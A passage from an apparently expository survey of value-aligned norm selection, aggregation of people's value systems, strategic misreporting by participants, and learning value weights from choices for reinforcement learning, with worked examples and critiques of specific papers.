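| Adoption, as judged by each value | 0.44, 0.61 | −0.64, −0.58 | −0.09, 0.12 |
| Divorce, as judged by each value | 0.56, 0.76 | −0.33, −0.18 | 0.01, 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

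A prohibition's score is the negative of the score for the corresponding permission. The program therefore permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues point out that religious Swedes judge the two actions more favourably than non-religious Albanians do, so one has to know what people in a country take its values to mean as well as how the country ranks them.

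The values affect the scores in this example less than they seem to. Each judgement appears to be a group's average answer. If so, weighting the two judgements by each group's share of the sample and adding them gives the average answer of the whole sample, and splitting the respondents by height instead of religion would give the same scores. In effect, the method permits an action if the average answer is favourable and prohibits it if the average is unfavourable. Leaving the action unregulated cannot win unless the average is exactly 0, because otherwise either permission or prohibition has a positive score. For Albania, the method bans divorce even in justified cases, based on answers only moderately below the middle of a ten-point scale. Serramia and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration.

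### Many minor norms against one important one

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar attribute another weakness of adding up scores to "mediocre norms". These norms slightly promote less important values but do nothing for the most important ones, and enough of them together can outweigh a norm that promotes the most important value.

At the airport border, free crossing promotes free movement. Six other candidate norms promote safety by requiring travellers to show an identity card, show a passport, pass a security check or fill in a customs form, with separate versions of the customs form norm for everyone, for foreigners and for locals. The policymaker ranks free movement above safety, so their weights are 2 and 1. Free crossing scores 2, but a passport, a security check and a customs form together score 3, so travellers face all three checks. The same objection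 applies to the 2023 method, which adds up scores and sets weights in the same way.

In their 2020 paper, Serramia and colleagues avoid choosing weights. The policymaker only has to state which values each norm promotes, and the method has three steps:

1. Rank the norms. A norm that promotes a higher-ranked value comes before one that promotes only lower-ranked values. The ranking rule, called lex-cel, comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences.
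2. Rank the norm systems. The system with more norms of the top rank wins. If two systems have equally many, the next rank decides, and so on.
3. Choose the highest-ranked system that is sound.

At the airport, free crossing is the only norm of the top rank, so it outranks any number of safety norms. Writing out the whole ranking takes a lot of computation, because seven norms form 128 possible systems and every additional norm doubles the number. Serramia and colleagues therefore turn the problem back into maximising a sum. Each norm of the lowest rank gets 1, and each norm of a higher rank gets one more than the total for all the norms below it. Here, each safety norm gets 1 and free crossing gets 7. They prove that maximising this sum selects the same norms as the full ranking.

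This brings back numerical weights, but they follow from the ranking and the list of norms, so nobody has to estimate them. The weights can become very large. With nine norms in each rank, they are 1, 10, 100 and so on, and by the seventeenth rank they have more digits than ordinary computer arithmetic keeps. A program could avoid this problem by settling one rank at a time.

In 2018, Serramia and colleagues proved that choosing norms is NP-hard even when values are left out. But a standard solver on a desktop computer took only about 280 seconds on average on their hardest setting with 5,000 norms. For comparison, a French website that invites citizens to help write laws had collected 1,411 proposals by late 2017.

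### What a ranking leaves out

Because the method uses no weights, no gain in safety can justify restricting free movement if free movement ranks higher. The method also cannot distinguish between norms that promote the same values. If safety ranks first, it selects norms that require a travel document, a security check and a customs form. Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions, one with a passport and one with an identity card. Their rules in fact give six, because either document can be combined with a customs form for foreigners, for locals or for everyone, and all three forms count equally.

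If the policymaker ranks the two values equally, the safety norms outweigh the others three to one because there are more of them. When values tie, the method is therefore as prone to selecting mediocre norms as the method it replaces. Someone who wanted more border checks could get them by splitting one check into several norms.

The 2020 version also records which values a norm promotes, but not which it demotes. The 2018 airport example suggests why demotion matters. The reported solution lets everyone cross freely and makes either locals or visitors fill in a form. But the form totally demotes free movement, so free crossing alone scores higher under the paper's formulas. The reported solution makes sense only if demotion was left out of the calculation. The 2020 version avoids this problem because the policymaker declares free crossing exclusive with every other norm. Serramia Amoros's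 thesis adds labels for degrees of promotion and demotion, so a policymaker can express them without numbers.

In *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (2021), Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues extend the 2020 method to other choices, such as which students a school should admit when its policy ranks their characteristics. They argue that turning qualitative information into numbers can introduce errors and biases. The 2023 paper nevertheless returns to numbers, which can express how strongly a norm affects a value.

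### Acts or outcomes

Montes and Sierra, who judge norms by their outcomes, object that in this line of work the policymaker states which values a norm supports "without further justification". The later 2023 paper derives this support from judgements of actions, but the policymaker also supplies those judgements. Sierra and colleagues go further and hold that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of actions aligned with it.

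Serramia and colleagues call their approach inherently utilitarian in the 2023 paper, but their *Value-aligned AI* warns against reading the numerical method as a strict form of consequentialism. Both descriptions are fair, because the method adds up gains and losses as a utilitarian would, but these are not observed or simulated consequences.

The best argument for judging norms by their outcomes is that a norm can fail. A duty to clean scores 0.4 for civility whether everybody obeys it or nobody does. Adding up the scores of individual norms can also miss how they depend on each other. For instance, a fine for tax evasion looks useless when rated by itself, because it works only if someone catches the evaders.

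Judgements of acts also often contain predictions. Serramia and colleagues consider kicking garbage uncivil because it could scatter rubbish, block someone's path or hurt someone, and a simulation could check how often these things happen. The thesis shows how such a judgement can be wrong. In its version of the game, throwing garbage aside when nobody is near scores 0.8 for civility, almost as much as taking it to a bin. Under the 2023 formula with the same weights, a duty to throw garbage aside whenever nobody is near scores 1.3, while a duty to use the bin combined with a ban on throwing garbage aside scores 1.1. A simulation that counted the garbage on the street would presumably favour the bin.

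Some norms matter even if they don't affect what happens. Suppose a country bans adoption by same-sex couples at a time when no such couple wants to adopt. The society passes through the same states with or without the ban, so a score based on outcomes would be neutral, though many people would call the ban discriminatory. One could include the law in the description of each state, but the designer would then have to decide how bad it is to have such a law, which is the kind of direct judgement that Montes and Sierra wanted to avoid. The same problem arises with how people reach a result, such as whether the richer agent shared its coins or the poorer one stole them.

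Simulations also depend on the policymaker's opinion, because someone has to choose the model and the formula for each value. In the tax society, the norms tuned for fairness trapped honest agents in poverty, and this had no effect on the score. A citizen who disagrees with a rating of 0.8 for cleaning can say so and see what changes, which takes much less work than disputing a simulation.

Whether it is better to judge a norm by the act it regulates or by its outcomes probably depends on the value. Economic equality concerns how wealth is distributed, and judging a tax by the kind of act it requires gives little information about the distribution it will produce. Respect and honesty concern how people treat each other, so judging the act comes closer to what the value means. A policymaker could also combine the methods, since the 2018 version accepts any rating between −1 and 1, including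 one measured by simulating a society with and without the norm. But the program would still add up the ratings, so it would not account for how norms depend on each other.

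## Combining the values of many people

A degree of alignment is always relative to somebody's values. In most of the methods described so far, a designer or policymaker supplies those values. But the people who live under a norm may disagree about which values matter most and what each value means, so calculating a single degree for the whole group requires a rule for combining their views.

### Why the order matters

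When Ana and Ben disagreed about a norm's effect on security and privacy, the order of combining mattered because one step took the lower of two numbers. It can also matter when every step is an average. Suppose Ana gives security three quarters of the weight and Ben gives privacy three quarters:

| | Security | Privacy | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 (weight 0.75) | −0.2 (weight 0.25) | 0.55 |
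| Ben | −0.2 (weight 0.25) | 0.8 (weight 0.75) | 0.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

Combining each person's values first and then combining across people gives 0.55. Combining across people first gives 0.3 for each value, and therefore 0.3 overall, whatever the weights. Both Ana and Ben think the norm is good for the value they care about most, and averaging across people first loses this information.

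Sierra and colleagues show that the order doesn't matter if both steps use the ordinary average, because either way the result is the average of all four numbers. The same holds for weighted averages if everyone uses the same weights.

### A consensus with an adjustable parameter

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, combine the people first. Each person's value system has two parts: how each value judges certain actions, and how strongly the person prefers one value to another. The method finds a separate consensus for each part, by looking for the numbers that are closest to everybody's. For a single number, the consensus c is the one that minimises

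(Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is person i's number, wᵢ is that person's influence, and p is a parameter of at least 1 that the decision-maker chooses. If there are several numbers, the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose three people with equal influence divide their weight between privacy and security, and give privacy 0.2, 0.3 and 1:

| p | Consensus | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
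| 1 | 0.3 (the median) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 (the mean) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.6 (halfway between the extremes) | 1.1 | 0.4 |

As p grows, large distances count for more, and at infinity only the largest one counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. The utilitarian label fits only if a person's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance. If it grows with the square of the distance, p = 2 minimises total dissatisfaction.

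### One value system for Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on the European Values Study, with each of 34 countries as one "person". The values are again religion and permissiveness, weighted as in Serramia and colleagues' example. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, report these consensus weights for religion:

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
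|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries count equally | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Countries count by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, because large countries such as Germany and France lean that way. At p = ∞, population has no effect. The result is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), wherever the other 32 countries fall between them.

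Lera-Leri and colleagues find that religion comes first for every p when countries count equally. At p = 1 this result is arbitrary, because seventeen countries put religion first and seventeen put permissiveness first. Any consensus value between the two middle countries, Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, minimises the distance equally well, including 0.49, which would have put permissiveness first.

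The value of p can change which norms a policymaker chooses. When countries are weighted by population, Serramia and colleagues' formula scores a norm permitting same-sex couples to adopt children at 0.11 for p = 1, −0.03 for p = 2 and −0.12 for p = ∞. Their program would therefore permit these adoptions at p = 1 and prohibit them at the other two values.

### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

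The 2024 paper adds a consultation about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, in the Netherlands. In 2020, residents divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices in writing. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes how to estimate people's values from such answers. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 of the resulting value systems, each of which ranks five values from 1 (most important) to 5:

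| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| ∞ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At p = infinity, no value ranks above another in the consensus. Moving from p = 1 to p = infinity reduces the largest gap between a person's ranking and the consensus from 3 places to 2, but raises the average gap by 8 per cent.

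The value systems also record, with a 1 or a 0, whether a person considers a value relevant to a policy. Only intermediate settings of p preserve any information about these judgements. At p = 1 every entry of the consensus is 0, because no value is considered relevant to any policy by a majority. The closest is leadership, which 45 per cent connect with the policy of letting the municipality take the lead. At p = infinity every entry is 0.5, because for each entry at least one person has a 1 and another a 0. At p = 2 each entry is the percentage of people who consider the value relevant to the policy.

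Averaging what people mean by a value can produce a meaning that nobody holds. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both put security first, but one wants more citizens to own guns and the other wants strict gun control. The consensus will put security first too, but its idea of security may suit neither of them. The paper suggests splitting such a value in two, leaving it out of the consensus, or looking for several consensuses.

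### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, look for several. Each agent has a value system and two limits on how far it will concede, one for its judgements and one for its weights. No central program collects everyone's data. Instead, each agent repeats these steps:

1. It moves its numbers towards those of the agents it is connected to.
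2. It moves them back towards its own original view, by an amount that shrinks over time.
3. It drops any connection to an agent whose numbers are now further away than either agent's limit allows, and connects to agents that have come within the limits.

The agents end up in groups, each with its own agreement. Within a group, the agreement maximises the sum of the members' utilities. For a judgement x, an agent's utility is

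−((x − xᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ))²

where xᵢ is the agent's own judgement and ωᵢ is its weight for the value in question. The best agreement is then an average in which each agent counts in proportion to 1/(1 − ωᵢ)². In the paper's example, four friends rate how safe it is to travel by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The ordinary average is 3.5, but the formula gives 3.1, because the friend with a weight of 0.6 counts four times as much as the one with 0.2.

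Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation and on the European countries. Nobody in either data set had stated how far they would concede, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between all pairs of participants:

| Limit | Groups in the consultation | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pairs are closer | 45 | 11 |
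| Half of pairs are closer | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters of pairs are closer | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With eight groups instead of one, the average distance between the weights of people in the same group falls from 0.25 to 0.08. One group ranks becoming an energy supplier for the whole country first among the six policies, and another ranks it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do not give the groups' sizes, though, and this policy received the fewest points in the consultation as a whole.

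The countries fall into two groups. One is mainly Eastern Europe with Italy and Portugal, where religion weighs more, and the other is mainly Western Europe. Adoption by same-sex couples is judged negatively under both values in one agreement (−0.62 and −0.38) and positively in the other (0.11 and 0.32). The paper attributes the more favourable judgements to the religious group, but the figures for individual countries show the opposite, so the labels are probably swapped.

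Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their method achieves much better utilities than Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. Part of this advantage is expected, because the comparison uses the utility formula that their own method maximises, and because an agreement for a smaller group can always stay closer to its members' values. A municipality that needs one energy policy would still have to choose among eight agreements.

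The procedure can also produce agreements that exceed some members' limits on how much they will concede. The problem statement requires each agreement to stay within every member's limit, but the procedure only compares connected agents with each other. Suppose five agents rate a policy at 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, give the value equal weight, and will concede up to 0.5. Each is within 0.5 of the next, so they can form a chain and settle on 1.8, which means the agents at the two ends concede 0.8 each.

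### Judging a norm by someone else's values

People can also settle on norms by negotiating, without first agreeing on a value system. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) and *Perspective-dependent value alignment of norms* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2024) describe agents that estimate how a norm looks to others. To estimate how well agent β would think a set of norms is aligned with a value, agent α averages the scores of the final states, as Montes and Sierra do, but applies the semantics function using the beliefs it attributes to β instead of its own. If the value is equality, for example, α calculates the Gini index from the incomes it thinks β knows about. To estimate how likely each final state is, α writes the norms in a formal language, a program turns them into a game, and α assumes that the players will reach an equilibrium. The estimates can be nested, so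 that α estimates what β thinks γ thinks.

An agent can use these estimates to make proposals that others might accept. Suppose α's own scores for three tax rules are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and it estimates β's scores at −0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If β will reject any rule it scores below zero, α should propose the second rule. Montes regards such a negotiation as a way of combining values, and notes that the result depends on how much power each agent has.

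The change of perspective is incomplete because α uses its own predictions of what people will do, even when β would predict something else. Two people who agree that equality matters often disagree about a tax because they expect it to have different effects, and this model does not capture that kind of disagreement.

### A minority with an intense preference

Abia and colleagues mention a proposal to replace stairs with ramps, which makes a great difference to a few residents and almost none to the rest. Suppose 99 residents give accessibility a weight of 0.1 and one wheelchair user gives it 0.9. The consensus weight is 0.1 at p = 1, about 0.11 at p = 2 and 0.5 at p = ∞.

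At p = 1 the wheelchair user has no effect on the result, and would still have none with a weight of 1. At p = ∞ the wheelchair user counts as much as the other 99 people together. That setting would equally protect someone with an extreme opinion about something trivial, because the formula measures how unusual a view is and not how much is at stake. Abia and colleagues suggest a low p when the outliers only want to sabotage a consultation and a high p when they are a disadvantaged minority. The decision-maker therefore has to judge the minority's claim before combining the values.

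Separate agreements do not solve this problem. The wheelchair user could get an agreement that fits perfectly, but the town would still have to decide whether to pay for the ramps.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' utility formula responds to intensity, perhaps too much. When applied to the published weights of the 34 countries as a single group, it gives Georgia about a third of the total influence and raises the weight of religion to about 0.7, which is higher than in any of Lera-Leri and colleagues' results.

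### Strategic misreporting

The person who gives privacy 0.2 in the three-person example would like a lower consensus, and could pretend to give it 0. At p = 2 this lowers the consensus from 0.5 to 0.43, and at infinity from 0.6 to 0.5. At p = 1 the consensus is the median, which stays at 0.3, so the lie has no effect. This follows from a theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1980. If people's positions lie on a single scale and everyone prefers results closer to their own position, nobody can gain by lying when the rule picks the median.

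When the parameter is set to infinity, whoever is at an extreme has a strong incentive to lie. If the Czech Republic's weight for religion had been 0 instead of 0.22, the European consensus on religion would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.47, and permissiveness would have ranked first.

Moulin's theorem helps less when people care about the resulting norms rather than the consensus itself. Suppose three people give religion weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The third person thinks that both religion and permissiveness favour adoption by same-sex couples, but the median judgements are −0.3 for religion and 0.2 for permissiveness. With the median weight of 0.6, permitting adoption scores 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.10, so the program prohibits it. If the third person falsely reports a weight of 0 for religion, the median weight falls to 0.3, the score rises to 0.05, and the program permits adoption.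 This is possible because the method combines weights and judgements separately.

People can manipulate rankings too. Suppose three people rank cost first, nature second and leadership third, and two rank nature first, cost second and leadership third. Cost wins with an average position of 1.4, against 1.6 for nature. If the two who prefer nature pretend to rank cost last, cost's average becomes 1.8 and nature wins. Averaging positions therefore also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the group's order of cost and nature changed although nobody's own order of the two did. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet this condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator.

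Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it does not directly apply to numerical weights, provided that one person's numbers are comparable with another's. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if people may rank three or more options in any order, and every option can win, then the only rule that never rewards lying is to let one person decide. It applies to the final choice of one norm system from several, unless something restricts which preferences people can have. Abia and colleagues note that Lera-Leri and colleagues' method has some standard properties from social choice theory in special cases, but that its formal properties are otherwise largely unstudied.

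Lying is probably most rewarding under Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' formula. If the friend who rated the car's safety at 7 claims to give safety a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.2, that friend's influence rises from 1.6 to 100, and the agreed rating rises from 3.1 to 6.6. The others can avoid this only if their limits are tight enough to disconnect them from that friend. A negotiating agent can similarly mislead others by acting as if it held values that would make a compromise unacceptable.

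## Learning values from choices and behaviour

People can lie when they report their own value weights, and even honest people may find it hard to put a number on how much they care about privacy. Some researchers therefore try to infer values from people's choices, since faking a preference in daily behaviour is harder than writing down a false number.

Learning values involves learning what a value means in a given setting, which a semantics function expresses. For example, a route might count as sustainable because it burns little fuel or because it avoids residential streets. It also involves learning how much a person weighs that value against others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. They assume that members of a society roughly agree on what values mean but rank them differently, so they learn one set of meanings for everyone and separate weights for each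 agent.

### Behaviour and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from an agent's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is the best way of earning it. Usually more than one reward fits. If an agent always picks action a over b and c, any reward that ranks a highest fits, and the choices don't show whether b is better than c. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every action is then equally good.

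In preference-based learning, people compare pairs of options, including options they would never choose. A program gives each option a score and usually turns the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(first option preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of the two options. In the earlier route example, the highway scores −1.2 for sustainability and the city route −2.0, so the probability that someone calls the highway more sustainable is 0.69. The program adjusts the scores until the probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible.

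### Two drivers who always take the same road

Suppose Dora and Emil both care about efficiency and sustainability. For Dora, efficiency means little time and sustainability means little fuel, and she gives efficiency twice the weight. Emil thinks that a car also harms its surroundings by being on the road for longer, so for him sustainability means little fuel and little time. He weighs the two values equally. Their totals for any route are:

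- Dora: 2 × time + fuel
- Emil: time + (fuel + time) = 2 × time + fuel

The totals are the same, so Dora and Emil choose the same route on every map. An observer therefore cannot learn from their trips, however many there are, that Dora puts efficiency first and Emil does not.

A question about sustainability alone can reveal a difference between Dora and Emil. For example, a country road scores −3.5 for time and −0.9 for fuel, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Dora finds the country road more sustainable (−0.9 against −1.2), and Emil finds it less sustainable (−4.4 against −3.3). Neither would drive on it, so their trips would not show this difference.

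Even when everyone agrees on what the values mean, a choice only narrows their weights to a range. For example, anyone who gives efficiency less than about 2.67 times the weight of sustainability prefers the highway to the city route. Further choices narrow the range only if they involve different trade-offs.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deal with differences in meaning by learning the meanings first, one value at a time. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and rate from 0 to 1 how much better one is than the other according to that value. A neural network then learns step-by-step rewards that reproduce these ratings. The researchers prove that if the network reproduces the ratings exactly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, its scores for those trajectories differ from the true ones only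 by a constant.

People would struggle to give such exact numbers, so the paper suggests having them rate each trajectory on a scale and using the ratings as the scores a and b. The weights then depend on the rating scale, just as they depend on the units for time and fuel. If the experts on one value spread their ratings twice as widely as the other experts do, the program will give that value half the weight it should have.

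The second step finds an agent's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The program guesses the weights and computes how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each state. It compares these counts with the real agent's, adjusts the weights and repeats.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. They did not compare their method with others. In the first test, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives whatever the risk). In the second, drivers on 714 road segments based on the Shanghai network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned meanings ranked at least 98.7 per cent of random pairs of trajectories correctly in the first test, with 10,000 comparisons per value, and all of them in the second, with 7,000.

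The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002. For the drivers, it reproduced every route but got some of the weights wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

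According to the paper, roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can lead to the same routes. Another likely reason is that the drivers always take the best route, so their choices show only which route is best. The firefighters act partly at random but choose better actions more often, so their choices show how much better one action is than another.

The driver in the first row does not care about sustainability, but the program gives sustainability a weight of 0.15. This does no harm while the roads and cars stay the same. If electric cars, for instance, weakened the link between time and fuel, the learned weights could favour slower routes that the driver does not want.

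The test was also easier than a real application, because the program received each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of trips. The method assumes that values drive choices and that other motives only break ties, so a driver who takes the highway because it passes a friend's house would look like someone who cares about fuel.

### Groups of train passengers

One set of weights for a whole society misrepresents many of its members, and separate weights for each person are hard to learn from a few choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, look for a small number of groups, each with its own value system. They used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train connections that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

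The three values are time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The researchers defined these without asking the passengers what they meant to them. They counted the shorter trip as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a trip as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28 per cent of cases where this rule did not determine which trip was more comfortable, the program could rank the trips for comfort in any way.

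The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each passenger to the group whose value system best predicts that passenger's choices.
2. It adjusts each group's weights to fit its members and pushes the most similar groups apart. It also adjusts the shared meanings of the values, with a penalty that grows if they stop matching the researchers' comparisons.

An outer loop keeps several good solutions and randomly alters some of them so that the search does not get stuck. The researchers judge a solution by two measures. *Representativeness* is the average share of a passenger's choices that the group's value system predicts. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar value systems disagree. The researchers divide conciseness by the share of choices predicted wrongly.

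A single group predicted 80.7 per cent of choices. Two groups had the best ratio but predicted only 81.5 per cent, so the researchers preferred three, which predicted 84.5 per cent:

| Passengers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The program had no information about why people were travelling, but 23 per cent of the group that puts time first were on business, compared with 9 per cent of all passengers. Shoppers were twice as common in the group that puts cost first as among all passengers, but that amounts to only about six people.

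A baseline model that ignored values and scored routes directly predicted 96.4 per cent of choices. The paper does not report testing the models on choices held back from training, so part of this figure may come from memorising the data. A second baseline learned the meanings first and the weights afterwards, as in the firefighter study, and predicted only 75 per cent.

An example in the paper shows why the order matters. Suppose train A is the fastest and most expensive, B is the slowest and cheapest, and C is in between on both. A passenger likes A best, then B, then C. Score A at 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, and B the other way round. If C scores 0.3 on both, any weight for speed between 0.5 and 0.7 gives the passenger's ranking. If C scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for cheapness, its total always lies between those of A and B, so no weights can put it last. Both sets of scores agree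 with the passenger's ranking of the trains on each value. Those rankings show which train is better on a value but not by how much, and the program uses the passenger's overall choices to set the amounts.

This freedom makes the passengers' weights hard to interpret. With a single group, comfort got a weight of 0.99. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program exploited the 28 per cent of cases where it could rank comfort freely. The network that scores comfort also receives each trip's time and cost, so it can score a fast or cheap trip as comfortable. When the researchers relaxed the penalty that protects the meanings, the weights became 0.50 for comfort, 0.35 for cost and 0.15 for time. The group of 262 passengers may therefore include many who like fast or cheap trains.

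### Asking more questions during training

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the grouping method to sequences of decisions and also learns a policy for each group. The algorithm starts from a stored set of comparisons. A simulated agent then acts according to the current estimates, and at regular intervals randomly chosen members of the society compare some of the resulting trajectories, both by each value and overall. The algorithm uses their answers to update the meanings, weights, groups and policies. The new comparisons matter because the stored ones may include little of the behaviour that the learned reward will produce.

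The paper tests this on 15 simulated firefighters with five different value systems, and on 28 agents with 14 value systems who judge a car by whether it arrives, spares pedestrians and avoids bumps. One baseline is the 2025 grouping method, which asks no further questions. The other is PbMORL, an existing algorithm that asks for comparisons under many different weights but does not look for groups. The loss in this table is the largest gap, for any weights, between the learned policies and policies trained on the true rewards:

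| | Firefighters: comparisons predicted | Firefighters: loss | Car: comparisons predicted | Car: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 grouping method | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.2 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

The 2025 method predicted more than 90% of the firefighters' comparisons, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. A reward can rank most pairs of trajectories as people do and still be badly wrong about the trajectories a trained agent seeks out. This problem also concerns AI safety researchers.

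The new method found only four to six groups among the 14 value systems in the car test, and its learned meaning of comfort differed from the agents' own on a quarter of the comparisons. In some runs, two of the learned value systems ranked trajectories differently but led to the same policy, so behaviour alone could not have distinguished them.

The method also needs far more answers than people could give. The published settings imply about 1.3 million comparisons by the 15 firefighters, each judged on two values and then overall. The paper lists reducing the number of questions as a condition for practical use.

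### Values in people's own words

These methods need a list of values to start with. Enrico Liscio and colleagues divide what they call *value inference* into three steps: finding this list, estimating each person's preferences among the values, and combining the results. For the first step they developed Axies, in which human annotators read opinions about a subject, with help from language software, and note the values they find. The resulting list can be more specific to the subject than Schwartz's ten values.

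The multi-objective paper points out that value inference does not include learning what a value means for particular decisions. People's own words can help with that too. If Emil writes that long trips are unsustainable because they clog the roads, he shows what he means by sustainability, which a record of his trips could not. In the Dutch energy consultation, researchers could check the points that residents gave each policy against their written reasons. But people can be wrong or dishonest about why they chose something.

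### Patient cases at Hospital del Mar

Researchers can also learn what a value means by showing people concrete cases and asking whether each one promotes it. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024), in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, planned such a study at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, on autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Several months of earlier discussions with three doctors had produced equations for only beneficence and non-maleficence, and these reflected only those doctors' views.

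The new study starts from 75 real cases. Five medical professionals pick out those where a treatment might promote one principle and harm another, and the researchers vary the details to create about 150 synthetic cases. Cases with conflicts are probably the most informative. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) similarly requires each clinical test question to involve at least two of the four principles, each of which must distinguish the two options.

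Ten doctors and nurses then work in two phases:

1. Each receives 15 cases, with the diagnosis, and predicts how a treatment would change the patient's condition. The condition consists of 13 variables, such as frailty, expected survival and discomfort.
2. Each receives 45 different cases, with the predicted changes but without the diagnosis, and marks every principle as promoted, demoted or not affected. Three people judge each case.

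A search program then looks for a formula for each principle that reproduces the answers, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It penalizes longer formulas, which makes the result easier to read than a neural network. The printed rules for building formulas also allow the participants' answer as an input. This is presumably a mistake, because the best formula would then just be that answer.

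The paper reports no fitted formulas, although its conclusion mentions a study already conducted. There may be no formula to fit for justice, because the researchers found no variables for it. Whether a treatment is just depends on how the hospital treats other patients, and each case describes only one patient.

The three variables for autonomy don't record whether the medical team did what the patient wanted. The doctors named three norms: to inform patients, to respect their wishes and not to pressure them. But the variables record only whether the patient understood the instructions, was informed about the treatments and decided without pressure. Any formula built from them must therefore give the same autonomy score whether the team respects an informed patient's refusal or operates anyway. This could matter in practice, because VALAWAI's project page *Medical Protocols* describes a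 planned tool that would give the hospital's staff feedback on the treatments they are considering.

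## Turning values into rewards for learning agents

A designer who knows which values matter and how much, either from a ranking or from weights learned from people's choices, can build those values into the rewards that train an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, reports that researchers often add ethics as an extra reward alongside profit or efficiency, or as a penalty for unethical behaviour.

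Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps these rewards separate. Each action earns one number per objective, so each policy has one total per objective. To compare policies, one usually multiplies each total by a weight and adds the results, as the drivers did with time and fuel. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the approach because it makes trade-offs between values explicit and lets a designer set a minimum score for each value.

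### Alignment as accumulated reward

The degree of alignment fits into this framework with a small change. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, replace the plain average over the steps of a path with a discounted sum:

Alignment of a policy = (1 − γ) × E[a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …]

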